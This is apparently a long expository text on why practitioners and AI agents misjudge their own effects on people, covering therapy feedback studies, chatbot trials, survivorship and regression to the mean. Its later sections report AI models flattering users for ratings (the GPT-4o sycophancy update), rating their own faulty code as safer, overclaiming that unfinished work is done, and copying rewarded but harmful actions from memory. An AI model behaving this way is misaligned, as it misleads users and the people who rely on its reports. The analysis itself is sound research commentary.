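Researchers have studied regular client questionnaires more than any other way to improve the record. Lambert describes the best-known version in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*. He began developing it in 1992 while advising an insurer that wanted its case managers to concentrate on clients who were not responding, and he is a partner in the company that sells it. Before each session, clients spend about five minutes answering 45 questions about the past week. Software compares the score with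 the expected course of recovery and alerts the therapist if the client is "not on track". The client can then fill in a second questionnaire on motivation, social support, recent life events and the relationship with the therapist, and the software suggests what the therapist might try.

De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration*, combined 58 studies of such systems with 21,699 patients. Patients whose therapists got feedback improved by 0.15 standard deviations more than other patients, but some of the studies were not randomised. Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems in Treatment*, included only randomised trials of common mental health problems. Their main analysis of 30 trials and 13,807 participants found an effect of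 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.21), which means that the average patient with feedback did better than about 56% of patients without it.

Reviews disagree more about patients who are not on track, for whom feedback should matter most. Rognstad and colleagues found an effect of 0.29 for these patients, and de Jong and colleagues found 0.17. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, which compares eleven meta-analyses, gives a range of 0.17 to 0.53. *Let's Talk About Us*, a newer interview study, describes the effects of feedback systems in general as robust but modest.

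Even these modest figures may be too high. Many studies measured success with the same questionnaire that produced the feedback, so therapists may have focused on its questions, or clients may have learned to give encouraging answers. In de Jong and colleagues' analysis, the effect was 0.19 in studies that relied on the feedback questionnaire and 0.08 in those that also used a separate measure. On the other hand, therapists often ignore the reports. In one Dutch trial, only half of the therapists used the feedback, and only their patients benefited from it.

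On average, 5.4% of patients got worse without feedback and 4.6% with it, a small difference that just missed statistical significance. The kind of feedback seems to matter. Among patients who were not on track, the effect was 0.04 when therapists saw only the raw scores, 0.12 when the system compared the scores with an expected course, and 0.36 when it also offered advice on what to do. These figures come from different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern, but they suggest that telling therapists about a decline does little good unless they know how to respond.

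The alert doesn't show her whether the program caused a client's lack of improvement. Suppose that in the running example the software flags all 40 clients who do not improve. The warnings for the ten clients whom the program held back would look just like the other 30. If the program were helpful and 80 clients improved, she would see 20 warnings that looked the same, though the program caused none of them.

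The second questionnaire helps only a little. Lambert reports that about a third of the clients who go off track have problems inside the therapy, such as a poor relationship with the therapist. Another third have problems outside it, such as a bereavement, and the rest have both. But a client who feels worse for any reason may well rate his therapist lower, and a client whose therapy is damaging his marriage will report a problem at home.

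Some alerts also come too early. In *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice*, about a fifth of the patients who had clearly deteriorated by the fourth session ended therapy clearly improved, though the numbers were small. Therapists who ask people to talk about traumatic memories expect some of them to get worse before they improve, but a therapist who assumes this of every client can explain away any alert.

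The alerts can also miss harm entirely, because they compare each client with an expected course based on other people in treatment. In the earlier example, a program cuts every client's gain from ten points to six. If a service calculates the expected course from its own past clients, it will expect six points, and a client who gains six will count as on track. An expected course based on clients from many other services would reveal the problem, but only if most of those services did not run the same program.

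A service could learn more from its alerts by randomly assigning half of the flagged clients to carry on as before and the other half to switch to a different method or take a break. If those who stopped the original treatment did better, it had probably been holding some of them back. This would answer the therapist's question of whether to continue treatment after an alert. A service that flags 20 clients a year would need 35 years to collect the 700 or so required to detect a ten-point difference, but 35 such services could do it in one year.

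## What an AI agent can see of its effects on people

Many people now ask chatbots for help with homework, break-ups and low moods. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of the 2,028 British adults surveyed had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts over many steps toward a goal, and this section covers agents that advise, teach or support people.

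If an AI agent had to judge from its own uncontrolled experience whether it does people good, it would have the text of its conversations, ratings from some users, and a list of who came back. It would have no exam results or medical records, and it would know nothing about people who never used it. Researchers have recently run several randomised trials of chatbots, so we can compare a record like this with what happened to the users.

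### Conversations that end better than they begin

People often turn to a counsellor at a bad moment, and the same is probably true of a chatbot. The largest published analysis of how those conversations go is Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which covers the company's own chatbot. From about 4.5 million conversations in April 2025, software picked out 131,484 in which people wanted something personal, such as advice about a relationship, coaching, counselling or company. The researchers left out romantic and sexual roleplay. In conversations with at least six messages from the user, they compared the tone of the first three with the tone of the last three, using a Claude model to rate tone from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). On average, users sounded slightly more positive at the end.

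Anthropic took this to suggest that Claude does not reinforce or amplify negative patterns, and called the absence of clear downward spirals reassuring. But it acknowledged that it had measured only the language people used within single conversations, so it could not claim any lasting benefit or say what caused the change. It also acknowledged that it had no long-term data and had not studied whether users became dependent on Claude.

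The most important caution, given in a footnote, is that users may state their problems early on and discuss them more neutrally later. Suppose a woman spends three messages describing how her boyfriend left her, and three more asking how to get her share of the deposit back. Her tone goes from negative (−0.5) to neutral (0), which counts as an improvement whether or not she feels any better. Many conversations about a problem would change in this way with any listener.

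People recover little on their own during a half-hour conversation, so natural recovery is less likely to mislead the agent than a therapist who sees a client for months. But the therapist can ask the same questions at the start and the end, while the agent is comparing a complaint with a discussion of what to do about it. If the agent took the change in tone as evidence that it had helped, that evidence would be weaker than the therapist's.

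Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) addresses the concern that a good average might hide a group of users who got much worse. Most changes in tone were close to zero, and large drops were uncommon. This is decent evidence that few people became visibly distressed while talking to Claude, but weak evidence about harm, because a harmful conversation can leave someone feeling better. For example, a man who suspects his family of plotting against him may feel relieved when a chatbot agrees.

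An agent that followed its users for weeks would face the usual problems of regression to the mean and natural recovery. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions that varied in whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, and the researchers warn that the fall might be due to the holidays or the time of year. People who began with high loneliness scores tended to end with lower ones, which the researchers say could be regression to the mean.

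A control group can show how much of a change an AI caused. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, slightly faster among students who had the AI. If the researchers had followed only those students, they would have credited the AI with the whole fall. The AI seems to have helped, but by less than its own record would have suggested.

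### Comparing users with people who did something else

An agent meets only the people who use it, so like a practitioner it has only the top row of the table, the treated people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggests how misleading that row can be. In the trial, 2,302 people talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked both groups how they were.

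| | Discussed a personal problem | Discussed hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much better the advice made followers feel than non-followers, on a five-point scale | 1.00 points | 0.98 points |
| Clearly worse on a depression or anxiety questionnaire | about 6–8% | about 6–8% |

An agent that had only the first column would see that three-quarters of its users acted on its advice and that they felt better than those who did not. This difference would not show that the advice works, because people who followed tips about their hobbies reported the same advantage. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons, much as the heart patients who took their placebo faithfully lived longer.

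The last row could mislead in the opposite direction, by making the chatbot seem harmful. About one user in 14 got worse after talking to it about a problem, but about the same share got worse after talking to it about hobbies.

Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. The trial doesn't show whether either group did better than people who talked to nobody. Each person had only one conversation, and the researchers used software to block replies it classified as harmful, so the results are weak evidence about heavy use or chatbots without such a filter.

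Trials that compare a chatbot with another pastime have found small effects or none. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health.

Researchers have to take a chatbot away to learn what it does to people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Over the two weeks, the first group's loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more than the second group's. The first group also saw more people in person and spent no more or less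 time working. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state or general well-being.

This is modest evidence of a small harm. Participants knew which treatment they had, and the long ban paid $80 while the short one paid less than $6. Perhaps for that reason, 86% of the long-ban group finished the main study and only 74% of the short-ban group did. If the people who left the short-ban group were less lonely than those who stayed, the long ban would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the uneven dropout, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out people who would have found that hardest.

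Zhao and colleagues point out that people who don't use AI are becoming rarer. An obstetrician in 1961 could compare her patients with women who had not taken thalidomide, but in a few years a chatbot company may struggle to find comparable people who have never used one. The agent may then have fewer people to compare its users with than a human practitioner, whose program usually reaches only a small part of the population.

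### Users who leave and users who come back

A therapist can call a client who stops coming. An AI agent usually can't find out why a user left, and may not even know that the user has left. A pupil who stops asking about fractions may have understood them, given up, or switched to another chatbot, and the agent's record looks the same in each case. Dropout and selective follow-up are therefore worse problems for an agent than for most practitioners.

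Survivorship bias can occur even within a single conversation. Anthropic measured changes in tone only in conversations where the user had sent at least six messages, because shorter ones contain too little text to compare. The figures therefore leave out people who quit after two upsetting replies, as well as people who got a useful answer at once.

The fact that users come back is also poor evidence that an agent helps them. In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 adults talked to a version of Llama, Meta's open model, for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. The warm versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month, and the researchers detected no difference in emotional or social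 health. People who used the warm versions still became more attached to them and more interested in having an AI companion in future.

In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. An agent that counted returning users would record these people as successes.

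The trial also assigned some people to discuss emotional matters and others to discuss politics. At the end of the month, the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have caused harm, however. When Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

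Frequent users create a different problem, a form of the clinician's illusion. An agent that gives each conversation equal weight mostly learns about the people who talk to it most. Fang and colleagues found that use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28, and that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end and saw less of other people. People who were becoming lonely for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more, so this does not show that heavy use harmed them.

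Anthropic checked whether a small number of heavy users had driven its results, and found at most 1.15 conversations per user in each category. But a ratio that low doesn't rule out heavy users driving the results. Suppose an agent has 1,000 users, and in a month 900 of them hold two conversations each while the other 100 hold 42 each. The heavy users then hold 4,200 of the 6,000 conversations. If researchers draw one conversation in every hundred at random, they will get about 60 conversations from about 52 people, which is also 1.15 per person. But about 34 of those 52 people will be heavy users, because someone with 42 conversations is much more likely to appear in the sample than someone with two.

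In this example, suppose that 70% of light users and 40% of heavy users are doing well. Then 67% of all users are doing well, but only about 50% of those in the sample are. If heavy users were doing better than light users, the error would make the agent look better instead of worse.

Anthropic went further in 2026 and kept only one conversation per user, which cut a sample of a million conversations to about 639,000. No one is counted twice, but heavy users are still more likely to be in the sample. A company could correct for this by giving them less weight, because it knows how many conversations each account has held. Practitioners rarely have figures that good, so although this bias is larger for an agent, it is also easier to correct.

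Researchers who survey users directly can also miss people who quit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. Its analysis of that pathway includes only people who were still using a companion at the second survey, so the result doesn't reflect those who had quit, whether because they had made friends or because the companion had disappointed them.

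### What the ratings reward

Ratings can make an agent look more helpful than it is, much as one-sided attribution does for a practitioner. This is because people rate how a conversation felt, usually before they know how things turned out.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 Americans spent three weeks either discussing personal problems with a chatbot or having no chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic (it told people what they wanted to hear), neutral or challenging. People rated the sycophantic one as more helpful, felt better after talking to it and had stronger intentions to follow its advice. But they ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500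 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

If a company picked between these chatbots by ratings, it would pick the one that left people slightly worse off. The difference in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics where agreeing with the user could do harm, such as ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. People spent as much time with others as before.

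The pattern also appears in real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the user might come away with false beliefs, adopt a moral judgment that was not their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, with fewer than one conversation in a thousand carrying a severe risk of false beliefs. In a separate set that users submitted with feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

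The risk was only potential, since the researchers mostly could not see what people did next. Some of the highly rated conversations may have done no harm, and the people who give feedback may be unusual. But in some cases the harm was visible, because users who had sent messages Claude drafted came back to say they regretted it, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". A user who gave the draft a thumbs-up, later regretted sending it and never came back would have left only the positive rating on record.

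Early ratings are particularly unreliable. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. The Cambridge-Somerville men also thought well of their program, but their counsellors could visit them at home, while an agent may have only the conversation and the rating.

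### Harm that happens somewhere else

A tutor can do harm that appears only in the exam. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes an experiment at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised mathematics with a plain version of ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not the answer, and some with no chatbot. All of them then sat a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the practice results.

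| | Practice problems solved, compared with pupils who had no chatbot | Test without AI, compared with pupils who had no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | most of the harm gone |

The plain chatbot's own record would have shown pupils solving far more problems than they could without it. Bastani and colleagues think the pupils used it as a crutch, getting the answers without learning how to find them. The practice scores correctly ranked the version with hints above the plain one, so a company comparing only its own two products would have chosen the better one. But pupils with the plain chatbot also scored well above pupils with no chatbot in practice, then scored below them on the test.

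A human tutor could also help too much, but she would usually hear the exam result, or at least see the pupil try a problem alone. The agent gets neither kind of feedback unless somebody arranges it. It could easily get some by regularly asking pupils to solve a few problems without help. Its logs may also show which pupils are at risk, though not how much they have failed to learn. FutureEd notes that Anthropic has reported many college students apparently using AI to obtain answers, and an agent could count how often each pupil asks for the answer and how often for an explanation.

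Such harm is harder to spot when it is unrelated to the purpose of the conversation. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, yet giving it up made them less lonely. Some said they had started asking relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas. Each conversation about a recipe may have gone well, but its log would not show that the user might otherwise have called their mother. A doctor who measured heartbeats could at least have counted deaths among the same patients, whereas an agent that helps with recipes would have to think to ask about loneliness.

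### What a caseload of millions adds

Therapists often leave a client's decline out of their notes, but an agent's logs can keep every word of a conversation, with the date and time. This should make it easier for an agent to find a gradual decline that shows in what people write, at least among users who keep coming back.

An AI agent can also work at a much larger scale than a human practitioner. One doctor could not have noticed the three extra deaths per hundred patients in the CRASH trial within a career. With a million people in each group, a company could reliably detect a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points, or about one person in 550. An agent is much better placed than any human practitioner to detect harms too small to notice in one caseload, as long as it has two comparable groups.

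Without a comparison group, scale doesn't help. The typical error in an estimate has two parts, a systematic one that is the same however many people are in the sample, and a random one that shrinks as the sample grows:

typical error = √(bias² + SD²/n)

Here SD is the spread of individual results and n is the number of people. In the earlier example of the distress questionnaire, regression to the mean made the clients of a harmful program seem to improve by an average of 3.75 points. A practitioner with 30 such clients would expect to see an average improvement between 1 and 7 points, so she might keep a little doubt. An agent with three million clients would see the 3.75 points to within about a hundredth of a point. The bias is the same for both, but the agent would have far more reason to feel sure of the wrong conclusion.

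A very large sample can also make a misleading comparison look conclusive. If Luettgau and colleagues had followed two million people, chance could not plausibly have explained the difference between those who took the chatbot's advice and those who did not, but the advice could still have had no effect.

Having a single model talk to everyone removes another source of evidence, the differences between practitioners. When 50 counsellors run a youth service, some will send boys to group sessions and others will not. If the boys in groups are arrested more often, a manager who pools the records may notice. The difference might be due to the kinds of boys each counsellor saw, but the manager would at least have reason to ask whether the groups do harm. If one model gives all its users the same kind of advice, there is no colleague with different habits to compare it with. Its replies vary, but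 largely because users ask for different things, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that the traits that shape a person's conversation may also affect whether he follows the advice.

Companies replace their models every few months, so users can be compared before and after a change, but this is weak evidence because other things change too. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released two new models. They could not tell whether the models were responsible, because different people may have begun to send feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more.

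The same error can occur with new features. If a company gives its agent a memory of past conversations, and users' feelings about the agent change over the following week, the company might attribute the change to the memory. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Each person's chatbot either remembered them, knew their answers to a long questionnaire, or knew nothing about them. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how useful and competent they thought it, came mainly from using it repeatedly, whatever it knew about them.

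Comparing rival companies' agents might restore some of the lost variation, but those agents may be growing more alike. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. If all the agents change in the same way, comparing them will not reveal a harm they share.

A company can deliberately vary what people receive much more easily than a youth service can, because it can randomly assign users to two versions of its agent without training anybody or setting up a waiting list. This solves most of the problems of comparing versions, provided that the company measures something that matters to users after they have left. Comparing the agent with no chatbot at all is harder because people who lose one chatbot can open another, which is why Zhao and colleagues had to block 36 of them.

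Companies also still have to decide what to measure. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about their relationships, but said that how to measure good guidance is still an open question. The company can count sycophantic replies in its logs, but it would have to ask users later to learn whether their relationships improved.

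## How AI systems draw conclusions from the outcomes they see

Even if a company gave its AI agent the later outcomes of its users and of comparable people who had never used it, the agent could still draw the wrong conclusion. Volunteers often do so when they see every record in a set of invented patients. Researchers have given much the same task to *language models*, the systems that learn from huge amounts of text and run most chatbots and agents.

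### Language models as doctors

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 1,000 made-up lists of patient records, each covering 20 to 100 patients. Some treatments were invented, such as a medicine called Glimber for a disorder called Drizzlemorn, and others were real, such as paracetamol for fever. Acting as the doctor, each model read a whole list at once and rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The correct rating was always 0 because recovery was equally common with and without the treatment.

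| Model | Average rating of the useless treatments | Ratings of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

All three models usually rated the treatments as having some effect. Their ratings were, if anything, slightly higher for the invented treatments, so they didn't simply reflect training data about paracetamol.

The study's design probably exaggerates the error. Carro and colleagues told the models to reply with a number and no explanation, so a model could not count the four cells of the table step by step. The scale had no values below zero, which also exaggerates the illusion in people. Their printed example list opens with 13 treated patients in a row who all recover, and they suggest testing whether the order matters.

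The same models did better when they could write freely. In an earlier paper with the same title, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) also had them write news headlines for 1,000 research summaries that reported meaningless correlations. One sample headline attributed a craving for avocado toast to clean air in Hilo. When the models wrote as journalists, 17.5% to 35.4% of their headlines claimed or hinted at a cause, compared with 22% in a study of press releases written by people.

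Experiments on newer models use other tasks, so they are only indirect evidence of whether current models would still overrate Glimber. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models, up to GPT-5.2, with groups of 100 people. In one task, 26 statements described members of one community and 13 described members of another. The same share of statements described good behaviour in each community (18 of 26 and 9 of 13). When choosing a teammate from one of the communities, people chose the community with fewer statements 46% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 12% of the time.

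Mai and colleagues count this as an illusion, but preferring the larger community is defensible. If we start with no idea how well either community behaves, a standard estimate adds one good and one bad case to each record:

(18 + 1)/(26 + 2) = 67.9% and (9 + 1)/(13 + 2) = 66.7%

A careful statistician who had to choose would therefore pick the larger community every time, by a hair.

Another of their tasks gives better evidence of a real error. It described events that might or might not be connected, such as a surge of emails around the time of a decision about a promotion. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain, people rated the connection at 4.3 on average and GPT-5.2 rated it at 6.2. GPT-5.2 did consider the order of events, and its rating fell to 2.6 when the decision came before the emails. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, also sometimes see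 connections between numbers that the evidence doesn't support. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) reports that they sometimes asserted patterns in random series, and that o3 and o4-mini offered explanations based on tarot and piano that did not fit the figures.

A model that can spot a missing comparison may still fail to mention it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, six business cases in which a correlation could not support a claim about causes. In one, managers made faster decisions after their company adopted AI, but there was no other company to compare it with. When asked for an academic examination of cause and effect, the models named a specific problem, such as the missing control group, in 92% to 100% of answers. When asked for advice to present at a management meeting, they did so in only 7% to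 18%. Nearly all of those answers came from the one case where the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five, where the user wanted a recommendation or help in explaining one, only one of 200 answers named a problem.

The academic prompt partly told the models what to look for, which makes the contrast larger. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored the answers, though it agreed with Okumura on 45 of the 50 that both scored. Still, an agent that supports people nearly always gets the other kind of prompt, such as a user asking what to say to her sister, rather than a request to review the evidence.

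### Records that contain only survivors

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests whether models notice that the failures are missing from their data. In the game, an agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, such as the engine, the wing and the antenna. It then sends drones on missions and sees the damage only on those that come back. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna reveals the drone's position to the enemy, so drones whose antennas break in bad weather survive more often. The agent therefore sees many survivors with broken antennas. If it takes this as a reason to protect the antenna, the enemy finds more of its drones.

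Each agent could fly 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which Chen and colleagues tested on 1,000 more. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 30 models, with 68% of its drones surviving, but the best possible designs would have saved 78% to 85%. The written explanations earned any credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. Letting models reason for longer did not consistently help, and some agents moved away from good designs they had already found.

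This is decent evidence that models from before mid-2026 did not reliably correct for survivorship on their own. We can't tell from it how much of the shortfall came from survivorship, because the scenarios also contained hidden causes and faulty measurements. The agents were also better informed than most practitioners, since they learned how many drones in each batch survived.

Tests of whether models recognise regression to the mean without a hint are hard to find. A researcher could easily build one from the earlier distress questionnaire example by telling a model that clients who entered a program because of high scores had improved from 69.4 to 65.6, then asking whether to expand the program. To pass, the model would have to ask how far such scores fall without help. A model that recommended expansion without asking would be endorsing a program that leaves people 4 points worse off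 than they would have been without it.

### How models judge their own work

An agent that reviews its own conversations has to judge them fairly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models, including GPT-5, to rate actions such as changes to computer code. Sometimes the action appeared in a new conversation as text from the user. At other times it appeared as the model's own earlier output. The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. (Khullar and colleagues use "attribution" for who did something, rather than for what caused an outcome.)

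The models' extra generosity toward their own work went mostly to bad work. In the coding test, ratings given in a new conversation placed a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to about 89% when models rated code in the same reply in which they had written it. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code. Telling a model outright that it had written something made little difference, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The bias was much weaker for work that another model or a person had written, so a company that tests its agent's judgment only on such work may miss the problem.

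Agents also overestimate how often they succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini agent estimated a 77% chance of success on tasks it had finished, but had succeeded at only 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs instead of reviewing their work tended to give the most realistic estimates. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often leave work undone and give a misleading account of it. It suggests that training may reward work that looks complete. On easy tasks, an agent that only claims to have finished gets the same reward as one that did the work.

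These findings come mostly from code and office tasks, where somebody can check the result. An agent that comforts people gets no such check, so it could overrate its own conversations for longer.

There is less evidence on whether models blame the user or the task when something goes wrong. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapts a classic psychology experiment by telling a model that it has succeeded or failed at a task and asking how far its own qualities explain the result. But the model hasn't done the task, so its answer is weak evidence about how an agent would explain a real failure. A better test would collect the notes an agent writes after conversations that ended badly, and check whether independent readers of the same conversations agree with explanations such as that the user "was not ready to change".

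### The GPT-4o update

A system can also learn from feedback without drawing any explicit conclusion, because its developers can train it on what users approve of. In this kind of training, the model writes responses, each response gets a set of scores, and the training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the added score and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check.

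Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, and the results looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing them with users who had the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April and later described the release as the wrong call. Its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes on the company's user forum, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

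An A/B test, like the lorcainide trial, can miss harm if the people running it watch the wrong outcome. Suppose a company randomly assigns 50,000 users to each of two versions. Thumbs-up ratings are 70% for the old version and 73% for the new one. A month later, 70% of users with the old version are doing well, compared with 67% with the new one. Neither gap is plausibly due to chance. If the company records only the ratings, it will correctly conclude that people prefer the new version, and will release it to everyone.

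The testers' impressions turned out to be a better guide than the A/B test, but this favours experience over controlled comparison less than it seems to, because the testers were judging behaviour they could see, not its later effect on anyone. They had not named the problem either, since most of their concerns were about tone and style. It is reasonable to infer from the model's behaviour that users ended up worse off, but OpenAI's account includes no measure of what happened to them afterwards.

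### Learning from remembered successes

Some agents learn while in use by keeping records of past cases and consulting them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 short histories of past actions and the feedback they received, for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave seven models these histories along with new requests. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the action that had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. None of the models did this without a history. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound.

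Shao and colleagues built the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the 60% measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often such records arise. They also let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved safely for about 60 of them, then abruptly began to behave unsafely. Shortly before the change, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it had begun to treat refunds as the way to please people. In the tests with written histories, telling agents to treat their memories as references instead of rules cut unsafe choices from 72% to 51%.

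Those memories held failures as well as successes, and the agents went wrong because the feedback measured approval. An agent that saves only its successes is also subject to survivorship bias. A designer might build it that way because successful conversations make good examples to copy.

Suppose an AI agent talks to 300 people who have fallen out with a friend. It urges 200 to confront the friend and mostly listens to the other 100. It then saves the conversations that turned out well and deletes the rest.

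| | Urged to confront the friend | Listened to |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 100 |
| Turned out well | 120 (60%) | 70 (70%) |
| Conversations in memory | 120 | 70 |
| Success rate in memory | 100% | 100% |

Deleting the 110 failures from the agent's memory makes both approaches appear to succeed every time. It also removes the number of times the agent tried each one, so nobody can calculate the 60% and 70% success rates from what is left. The memory still shows 120 successes for confrontation and 70 for the other approach, but confrontation has more only because the agent used it twice as often.

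When the next person arrives, the agent looks up similar conversations and copies the most common approach, which is confrontation. After another 100 people, it has saved about 60 more successes for confrontation and none for listening, bringing the count to 180 against 70. The worse approach looks better established each time the agent uses it. Mai and colleagues' results suggest that models could be prone to this, since the models usually favoured the community with more entries even when the other had a slightly better record.

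An agent that picked one saved conversation at random and copied it would do better. It would slowly come to listen more often, because a larger share of the listening conversations would be saved. Keeping the failures would help more, since the agent could then compare a 60% success rate for urging with 70% for listening. Even so, luck would produce a gap that wide about one time in eleven if the two approaches worked equally well, and the gap might also reflect whom the agent chose to urge and whom it chose to listen to. Neither memory would include people who had fallen out with a friend but never talked to a chatbot.

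### Whether knowing statistics protects an agent

There is a fair case that an agent built on a language model would be safe from these errors, since such models are trained on many texts about regression to the mean, survivorship and control groups. A company can also have its agent run the same check on every record, whereas a counsellor has to remember to doubt her impressions every working day. When Okumura asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", between 73% and 100% of the answers named a specific problem. A company could put that request into its agent's standing instructions.

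Models can also reason well when the evidence is good. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find which variables directly affect an outcome in simulated systems. Given the results of experiments that changed one variable at a time and held the others fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. An agent that reasons this well could notice that it has no control group, ask for one, and meanwhile report a range instead of a success rate.

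Models do worse when they have to collect the evidence themselves. Across 3,779 attempts by 13 models, Liu and colleagues trace 94.5% of errors to agents that reached a conclusion before they had gathered enough evidence. At the smallest budget in one set of tests, 90% of errors concerned variables the agent had never tested. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports a related failure, in which agents restored a simulated biological system to health without identifying what had gone wrong. An agent could likewise find a reply that cheers people up without knowing why it works.

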